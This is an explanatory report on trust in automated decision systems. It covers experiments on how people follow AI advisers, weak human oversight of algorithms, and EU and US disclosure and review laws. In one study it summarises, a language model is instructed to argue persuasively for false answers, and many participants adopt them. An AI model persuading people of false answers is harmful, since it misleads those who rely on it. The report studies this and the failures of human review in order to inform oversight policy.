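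The standard warning that a match is "not probable cause" means that an officer needs more evidence, but it does not explain that a line-up built around the match is weak evidence. It also omits how often a suggested person turns out to be the culprit, and for whom the software does worst. In 2019, a US government laboratory found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a match are Black.

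A detective was therefore adequately informed that the match was not proof, but was told little or nothing about several other facts. Experiments on general warnings have given mixed results, and they mostly tested people who had no rule for what to do next. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams is closer to the instruction to open the next day's badge file than to a general warning. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to bar officers from arresting someone on a match alone, or going from a match to a photo line-up without independent evidence. A count of later arrests would be needed to show whether these rules work better than the warning in capital letters did.

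### What case records cannot show

These cases became public because something went badly wrong and somebody was able to challenge it. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,000 members, and Manjang said he could not have fought Uber without his union, his lawyers and the equality regulator. Court records would not include a courier who found other work after a failed face check, or a manager who noticed that a flag was wrong and dismissed it. They therefore leave out both undiscovered harm and successful reviews.

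Private dispute resolution keeps still more cases from reaching a court ruling. Most American workers have agreed to arbitrate disputes with their employers, according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026). Arbitration is confidential, so a worker who proved that a system was discriminatory could be unable to tell colleagues who were affected in the same way. Settlements can have a similar effect. Manjang's ended the case before anyone had tested the software. The shortage of court findings about AI dismissals is therefore weak evidence that such dismissals are rare or usually fair.

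Known cases are not enough to calculate a rate of harm. In early 2025, the Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches. Eight would be 0.8% of the total if police had made 1,000 arrests after such matches, but 0.008% if they had made 100,000, and there is no national count. There are also probably more wrongful arrests than reporters had found.

Washington's teacher scores and Michigan's fraud findings are unusual in having known error rates, because someone rechecked the whole group. Of the scored teachers, 10% had the wrong rating, and 85% of Michigan's computer-only findings were wrong. Each rate describes one system over a particular period. Michigan reviewed its findings because so many people had complained. An agency whose software worked well would have less reason to conduct such a review, so averaging the results of these reviews would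 exaggerate how often automated systems fail.

Case records also rarely show what would have happened without the system. Principals gave poor ratings before value-added scores existed, and witnesses picked innocent people out of line-ups before facial recognition. A tribunal decides whether the employer or agency treated one person lawfully. Finding out whether the software made decisions worse would require comparing similar cases decided with and without it, and none of these courts or inquiries had such a comparison.

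## How confidence changes after errors

The evidence on how confidence changes after errors comes mainly from experiments and surveys, because court and inquiry records rarely show how much anyone trusted a system from one month to the next. In experiments, people lose confidence in a faulty system when somebody tells them which outputs were wrong, but if nobody does, they may keep following it even when it has been wrong every time.

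### Advisers that were always right or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in November 2026, reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most groups the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

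Some groups learned the right answer after each conversation, others only at the end. The table shows the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment | Right answer shown each time? | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
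| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. The adviser's record mattered only when people could see it. The researchers had run those experiments at different times, so they repeated the comparison in a third, randomly assigning people to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one each person had been most sure of and had got right, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Without feedback, the adviser that had never been right persuaded 48% of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be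 due to chance.

Of the people who had seen the adviser be right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of on average, compared with 38% of those who had received the same good advice without feedback. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more likely to follow the good adviser's first mistake. A manager could be similarly vulnerable if he had confirmed a year of flags as correct and an update then introduced the midnight fault.

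People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when they initially disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But rejecting some false answers did not make them warier of the adviser on the fifth question. In the second experiment, people rated the adviser that was never right as wrong more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as much.

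People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but being sure of a correct answer gave some protection against false ones. From the pooled experiments, the researchers estimate that the AI's false answers were about 17 percentage points less persuasive than its true ones when people had been 90% sure of their own answer, but about one point less persuasive when they had been 50% sure. A manager who has only a flag and a worker's denial to go on is closer to the 50% case.

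Trust in the AI also seems to start high. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements on the first question, when it had no record, while human advisers won 50%. After it gave four right answers, the AI won 90%, which was not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, which accounts for true answers being easier to argue for, shows a rise from 74% to 90%, so people may also gain some trust from a good record.

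Fraud software does not hold conversations with its users, and these participants earned nothing extra for being right. The third experiment included a version closer to a fraud flag, a single message that stated the answer without reasons. With feedback, the message persuaded 25% of people when its source had a perfect record and 6% when the record was very poor. Without feedback, it persuaded 19% and 16%. The message was much less persuasive than a conversation, but people again needed feedback to tell a good source from a bad one.

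### Errors the decision-maker never sees

To get equivalent feedback in the warehouse, the manager would have to learn after each dismissal whether the worker had really padded her hours. He normally finds out only if she contests the decision and wins. Suppose the software flags 100 workers in a month and he dismisses them all, 50 of them wrongly, and five of those 50 win tribunal cases. If he counts the other 95 dismissals as correct, the software will seem to be right 95% of the time, although it was right only 50% of the time.

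He also learns of errors late. If a case takes eight months, he will have acted on another 800 flags, about 400 of them wrong, before he hears of the first reversal.

Since 40 of the 50 wrong flags fall on night shifts, about four of the five successful claimants would be night workers. No single tribunal case would reveal that pattern, but a personnel department that logged reversals by shift might notice it within a few months.

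The manager is more likely to notice missed frauds, because money or stock eventually turns up short. He may then see the software's missed frauds and almost none of its false positives. He could lose confidence in the software for the wrong reason, because he might decide that it is too lenient and ask the vendor to make it flag more people.

### How far confidence falls, and how slowly it returns

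When errors are visible, a few can have a lasting effect. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, ran a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. Normally, the system was right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. For one group, it was wrong on every question from 11 to 15 while showing at least 70% confidence.

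Participants who saw the five errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that did not see them. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence, and their bets fell much less.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
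| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single error had no statistically clear effect on people's bets. More errors lowered bets, but the effect levelled off at about five, and bets had hardly recovered by the last 20 questions. By then, people in the five-error group had largely recovered their ability to judge the system's answers (90% right, against 92% for those who had seen no errors), but they were still less confident, betting 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

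The bets come closer to measuring whether people think the confidence figure tells them anything than whether they trust the system's answers, since a person could bet ten cents that an answer was wrong. The whole session took under seven minutes on average, so "lasting" describes the effect only within that short period. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften it.

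Whether a slow recovery in confidence is a mistake depends on what people have reason to believe about the system. Suppose a manager thinks his software is 90% likely to be good, meaning that 95% of its flags are right, and 10% likely to be poor, meaning that only half are. Poor software is ten times as likely to produce a wrong flag, so after seeing one, he should think the software is only about 47% likely to be good. A sharp fall in confidence is therefore reasonable. If he then confirms that ten flags are right, his confidence should rise above 99%. By that standard, participants who had seen dozens of normal answers after the errors stayed cautious for too long.

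They had one excuse, which is that nobody had told them why the errors began or ended. A system that has failed without explanation may fail again. Telling them that the fault was known and repaired would probably have helped, if that was true.

The manager can also recover his confidence only if he keeps checking. If he stops opening flags after the first bad one, he never sees the ten confirmations. His distrust then lasts because he isn't checking, which is also why his over-trust lasted.

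### Leaving a better adviser for a worse one

The best-known evidence that people give up on algorithms too quickly comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In three studies, the task was to use application files to forecast how well business students had done. In the other two, it was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, which in most of the studies meant their own.

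People's forecasts were worse than the model's in every study, with 15–29% more error in forecasts about students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airlines. In the four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 had seen the model do better, and they too tended to avoid it. This choice cost participants money; in the first study, betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on oneself.

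Seeing the model's errors also lowered people's confidence in it in every study, but seeing a person's errors lowered confidence in the person in only one study of four, even though those errors were larger. Similarly, in the 2026 adviser experiments, a mixed record reduced the AI's persuasive power far more than the human advisers'. People may assume that a machine will repeat its mistakes, which would be true of a programming error like the midnight fault.

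This finding is compatible with the finding that people defer to machines, because in both sets of experiments people started with a favourable view of the machine and visible errors lowered it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed everyone in the relevant groups the true outcomes, which a manager handling dismissals seldom sees.

Losing confidence in a system can bring a person's estimate of its accuracy closer to the truth. Her decisions still get worse if she then stops using a system that is more accurate than she is. The business-school participants correctly learned that the model was imperfect, but then switched to a less accurate alternative.

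In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. In half of the conditions, they also learned what each couple had decided. Seeing the outcomes raised trust in the AI more reliably than explanations of how the model worked did. Visible results can therefore build confidence in a system that performs well, though people can also overreact to a single case.

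Yet people's predictions hardly improved, partly because they overreacted in both directions. Some moved further than the AI's advice warranted. Others followed the AI, found that their own first guess had been closer, and then went against its advice on later couples. For example, someone who guessed 50% and then saw the AI's 70% might have gone down to 40%. One couple's decision is weak evidence about a model that predicts probabilities, since outcomes that a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% chance still fail to happen about three times in ten.

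### Distrust that spreads

A person who loses confidence in one part of a system may stop trusting the parts that work. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and maths questions and making the system confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected type and by about 0.5 cents on the other, even though the system was as good as before on the other type and the screen showed which type each question was. People only partly distinguished between the two types.

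In the warehouse example, 42 of the month's 100 flags concern night shifts, and only two of those are right, while 48 of the 58 day-shift flags are right. If the manager stops opening flags altogether, he spares 50 honest workers but misses all 50 cases of real fraud. If he ignores only the night-shift flags, he spares 40 honest workers and misses two cases. To do that, he has to know that the night-shift flags are unreliable, which the vendor could have told him. An undisclosed limit can therefore do harm both when the manager trusts the flags too much and later when he trusts none of them.

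Confidence may also depend on whether errors look like one problem or several. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) asked 54 people to solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. For some participants, it failed the same way each time, for example by misplacing a piece. For others, it froze once, misplaced a piece once and failed to grip a piece once. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the failures were all alike. Perhaps people found a familiar fault easier to anticipate or to attribute to a single cause.

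If that carries over to software, undisclosed limits should damage confidence more than known ones do. The midnight fault produces disputes involving a guard in March, a cleaner in May and a forklift driver in June. Someone who knows about the badge files can recognize the same fault in all three, but to anyone else they look unrelated. This is an extrapolation from a small laboratory study in which every failure was visible.

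### Explaining, admitting and correcting errors

An early set of experiments found that people who know why a system might err trust it more. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

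That result suggests that disclosure alone may not correct over-trust. An explanation such as "The software sometimes confuses overnight shifts" makes the error sound understandable and contained, so a manager might relax after reading it, even though 40 of the 42 night-shift flags are wrong. A note that also included that figure and an instruction to open the next day's file would be less likely to reassure him.

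Admitting a fault can have a similar effect. After a failure, the robot in the puzzle study by Tabatabaei and colleagues either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the exact failure and usually fixed it. Participants rated it higher when it acknowledged the failure, whether vaguely or exactly. The vague apology did not make the robot more reliable, so at least part of the improvement was in how people felt about it. Developers that want to keep their customers have an obvious interest in improving those feelings.

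The effects differ again when a second party corrects the error. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 157 people acted as students planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then caught the mistake. Every student ended up with a valid schedule. Students who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but trust in the AI did not rise when it made the correction. Whether the adviser called on the AI or it stepped in by itself made no significant difference, though with 157 people split across six versions, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

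These participants were in roughly the position of an affected person, who deals with a human and has little contact with the software. They held the human responsible. In the warehouse the roles are reversed, because the software makes the error and the manager passes it on. Kim and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but their result still suggests that a worker may lose trust in her manager even if the mistake began elsewhere and someone corrected it.

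### Managers, affected people and the public

The night worker knows that the software is wrong on the day it flags her, because she was there until six, but she knows this about only one case. The manager finds out eight months later, if at all. Her loss of confidence changes nothing unless the manager believes her, and she may doubt herself, as some postmasters did when Horizon showed losses they could not explain. The public hears mostly about cases that ended in a scandal or a court ruling. A fall in one group's confidence is therefore poor evidence that another's has fallen.

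Surveys cover the first and third groups better than the second. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's survey of managers. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States (OECD, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*). Managers tended to say that algorithmic management tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, but they worried that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health.

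Managers in an OECD survey were fairly confident in tools whose reasoning they could not easily follow. They may be confident because they rarely see the errors, or because the tools work well. The survey was the first of its kind across countries, so there are no earlier results to show a trend. Managers' opinions of such tools in general also reveal little about a fault in one of them. In the United States, 76% of managers said their firms provide at least ten of the 15 types of tool in the survey.

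Workers might well have answered differently. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, presents the same results as confirmation of unions' concerns about unchecked monitoring and weak protection. But TUAC is an interested party interpreting managers' answers, and its response does not show how much monitored workers trust the tools.

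*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the public. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG carried it out with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024. The New Times reports that 66% of people used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits from it, but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. It also reports that, at work, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% made mistakes because of AI.

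If the figures are taken at face value, more people use AI output unchecked than are willing to trust AI. Both figures can be right, because people can rely on a system to save time without much believing in it, and they may distrust "AI systems" in general while trusting the one they use. The 56% includes only mistakes that people noticed and attributed to AI. Someone whose errors affected a stranger, and who never heard about them, would truthfully have reported none.

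Gillespie's team had surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By the later survey, people in those countries used AI more but trusted it less and worried about it more. This is consistent with the claim that experience of undisclosed limits reduces confidence, but also with several other explanations. News coverage of AI grew enormously between the two surveys, as did worry about jobs. The question had also changed in meaning, since "AI" probably brought chatbots to mind for far more people in the second survey.

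For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times in six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Over the same period, participants became less confident that they could prove their answers to harder problems correct, but their confidence in the answers themselves did not fall as much. On the hardest problem, their confidence that they were right was about 35 percentage points higher than their accuracy, which was 48%. The study had no comparison group, and each round had only 21 to 36 participants, some of whom joined or left during the study.

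None of these surveys recorded which systems had undisclosed limits or what respondents had been told about them, so none can show that non-disclosure changed trust. If developers began publishing how often their systems fail, people who had trusted those systems too much might report less trust, and surveys would show a decline even though their trust had become better justified. To tell a justified drop in trust from an unjustified one, researchers would need to compare managers who had received a product's fault list with managers who used the same product without it, and check both groups' confidence against the product's actual errors.

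## Legal duties to disclose limits and review decisions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to disclose what their systems do badly, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act classes AI used for hiring, dismissal, credit and public benefits as "high-risk", and its main duties for those systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, affected people in Europe depend mainly on data-protection and employment law. In the United States, a California law on automated dismissals takes effect in July 2027.

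### Developer to deployer

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, a European Commission page, explains that these must cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Among other things, the developer must state:

- the accuracy the deployer can expect, and how the developer measured it
- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
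- known or foreseeable circumstances of use that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on

The disclosures Article 13 requires are similar to the specific notes that Cabrera and colleagues tested. But Article 13 does not require developers to report the share of flags that are wrong, so a developer could give an overall accuracy figure that hides it.

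Some products will be exempt from the duty for years. Under the Omnibus, a developer that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore buy a faulty product in 2029 and have no right to instructions that mention the fault. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

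When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus also requires the original developer to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed in that way, so a developer could avoid it with a sentence in its terms of use.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. Supporters of more disclosure could equally object that buyers must wait another 16 months for it.

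### Deployer to staff

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, override them and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles have also been postponed to December 2027.

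For a manager under pressure, Article 26 matters more than awareness of automation bias, because the authority and support it requires affect what he can do about a doubtful flag. Awareness of automation bias is more like a general warning, which had mixed results in experiments. Article 26 does not expressly require an employer to pass the developer's instructions on to each decision-maker, but it would be hard to call a manager competent if he had never heard of the system's main fault.

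Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required developers and deployers of AI systems to take measures on their staff's "AI literacy". Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. But the Omnibus has weakened the duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations once had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and now only have to support its development. A general course on AI might satisfy this without mentioning any limitations of the product staff use.

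### Deployer to the affected person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the EU a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. This right applies whether a person or a computer made a decision about them. Article 22 also allows decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

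The word "solely" seems to let an employer avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a score to a lender, which refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

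The ruling makes overreliance legally important, since the more closely a decision-maker follows a score, the more likely Article 22 is to cover the score itself. Such close reliance may be hard to prove. A manager who has followed all of the last 100 flags he received is plainly drawing strongly on them, but the worker he dismisses doesn't have the record that shows this.

A second ruling concerned what the explanation must contain. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational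 step would be enough. A company that claims that information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

An accurate explanation can fail to reveal an error. SmarterArticles describes research from Germany showing that the most popular technical methods for explaining AI decisions cannot establish whether a decision was wrong. These methods may identify the factors that lowered an applicant's score without showing that the score should have been higher. An explanation is more useful when it states a fact the affected person can check.

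Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention error rates. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer groups, argues that the explanations must allow people to challenge the decision effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an assessment predicting that the right will have limited effect alongside its GDPR equivalent.

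It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union did not postpone it, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and older systems are exempt from "this Regulation" except for its outright prohibitions. Read literally, the exemption covers every high-risk system now in use unless its design changes significantly after that date. A court might read it more narrowly.

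The Platform Work Directive should soon give people who work through apps firmer protection. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and entitles the worker to written reasons and a review. This covers the kind of deactivation the Uber drivers challenged in Amsterdam.

### California and Colorado

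California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 947*, 2026). *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that McNerney's office pointed to workplace monitoring products that had led to mistaken firings.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision. It cannot use the output if corroboration fails, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing, at the time of the decision, that it relied primarily on such a system. The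 employee can then ask for a meaningful description of the personal data the system used.

The act also shifts the burden of proof on the review rules to the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. British criminal courts, by contrast, still presume that a computer was working correctly.

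Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have entitled workers to a copy of their last 12 months of data and let them sue for damages themselves. The final act replaced the copy with a description and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also narrowed "worker" to "employee", so it may not protect drivers whom an app classes as self-employed. It does not cover hiring or require developers to disclose anything.

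Employers objected to the bill's breadth and cost. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by lawyers who represent employers, points out that the definition of an automated system covers much more than products sold as AI, and that the rules apply to employers of every size. The hospital employers' association opposed the bill as part of a coalition, according to California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* says he was concerned about its "unfocused notification" rules. The final SB 947 largely addresses that concern by requiring notice only when the employer has primarily relied on a system to discipline or dismiss someone.

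The objection about cost is stronger when the software is accurate and only the employer's losses count. In the earlier illustration, a check costs £50, and a wrong flag costs the employer £2,000 and the worker £20,000. Checking 100 flags costs £5,000. If half of them are wrong, the checks save the employer £100,000. If only one is wrong, the employer saves £2,000, which is less than the checks cost, but the worker avoids a loss four times the cost of all the checks. Employers with accurate software therefore have a valid complaint about cost, but the rule still protects workers who are wrongly flagged.

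California's privacy regulator has issued separate rules, which SB 947 leaves in place. Businesses that already use automated technology for important decisions, including dismissals, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give notice beforehand and explain on request how the system reached its output and how they used it. People can opt out unless they can appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision, or another exception applies. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, so approving flags without reading them would not be enough.

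Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations. People who receive an adverse decision can get an explanation and ask for human review. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and it gives individuals no new right to sue.

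### The midnight dismissal under each rule

The table applies these rules to the night worker's dismissal, assuming that each was in force and covered the warehouse and its software.

| Rule | Where it could have stepped in | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The vendor describes the midnight fault in its instructions | The manager may never see the instructions |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The manager has the training and authority to reject the flag | A reviewer aware of automation bias may still not know about the fault |
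| AI Act, Article 86 | The worker learns that the flag was the main reason for her dismissal | She has to ask, and by then she has lost her job |
| GDPR right to her data | She gets both days' badge records within weeks | The manager learns nothing about other night workers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | She can demand a human review and give her side | It does not apply if the manager really made the decision |
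| SB 947 | Someone has to corroborate the flag before the dismissal | The reviewer may use the same incomplete file |
| California privacy rules | She gets an explanation and perhaps an appeal | They do not apply if the manager's review was genuine |
| Colorado's new law | The vendor discloses known limitations, and she can ask for a review | Faults that nobody has found |

The vendor would have had the least excuse under Article 13, because its engineers had already logged the fault. But the AI Act might not cover the software, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and software that compares two sets of hours may do only that. Horizon would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason. SB 947 may cover more systems because its definition includes "data analytics", though it exempts databases and calculators.

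SB 947 has a different weakness. It lets the reviewer corroborate a decision "using data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated system] output". The manager could therefore reopen the same incomplete badge file and report that he had confirmed the flag. The act also lists witness interviews and personnel files as possible evidence, but does not require either. Its drafters could have added one sentence requiring evidence that the system had not used.

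The explanation the Court of Justice described in the Dun & Bradstreet case might have worked best here. If the warehouse had told the worker that it compared the eight hours she claimed with the two recorded on one date, she would probably have seen immediately that the hours after midnight were missing. The manager could have learned this by talking to her for five minutes.

### Whether human review can do what these laws expect

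Nearly all these laws rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that also rely on human oversight and argued that the evidence does not support them, because people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required. The policies may also do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who approved the output.

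In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the discriminatory system. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender but were still affected by participants' own biases. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

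The participants worked in the relevant professions, so this is stronger evidence about workplaces than most experiments with online volunteers. It is weaker evidence about the midnight fault, because the manager could have settled the night worker's case by opening one more file. Choosing between applicants takes judgement, and a biased recommendation may look reasonable in any single case.

Defenders of human review reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. In practice, this means enough time, real authority and evidence from outside the system. The tissue-sample and drone experiments give this some support, as do Michigan's fraud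 findings, which were wrong less often when officials were involved.

But even if this reply is right, much of Green's point stands, because a law can require a review without securing any of those conditions. SB 947 does not specify how much time or training a reviewer must have. Article 26 is better on authority and training, but "necessary support" is very vague.

Green proposes that agencies should have to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. An employer could test its oversight by adding known false flags to a manager's list and counting how many he rejects. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If the manager approved all the false flags, the test would show that his review was not protecting anyone, whatever the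 written policy required.

### What a wrongly dismissed worker can recover

The AI Act gives an affected person no right to compensation, and its fines go to public funds. According to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a national authority. However, the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had not yet appointed such an authority.

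Ordinary employment law, which varies by country, is usually the more direct route. In Britain, a tribunal that finds a dismissal unfair can order the employer to take the worker back or award compensation. As of December 2026, the part of the award for lost earnings is normally capped at a year's pay or less. When an employer dismisses someone for misconduct, the tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds and carried out a reasonable investigation, so an innocent worker can still lose. An employer that did not know about the midnight fault could argue that it reasonably trusted the software, so the vendor's silence might help the employer's defence. The worker would reply that a reasonable investigation includes opening the next day's file.

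Most employees in California have less protection, because an employer can generally dismiss them for a mistaken reason as long as it is not unlawful. SB 947 will add a $500 civil penalty per violation, and CDF Labor Law says the Labor Commissioner will also be able to seek reinstatement. The penalty alone is a modest deterrent. If a proper review costs $50, an employer saves money by skipping it unless it expects to pay the penalty for more than one in ten skipped reviews. Reinstatement and lawyers' fees would strengthen the deterrent.

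Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial loss and distress. The night worker could argue that the warehouse had breached Article 22 or its duty to keep her personal data accurate. She would have to prove the breach, the damage and the link between them.

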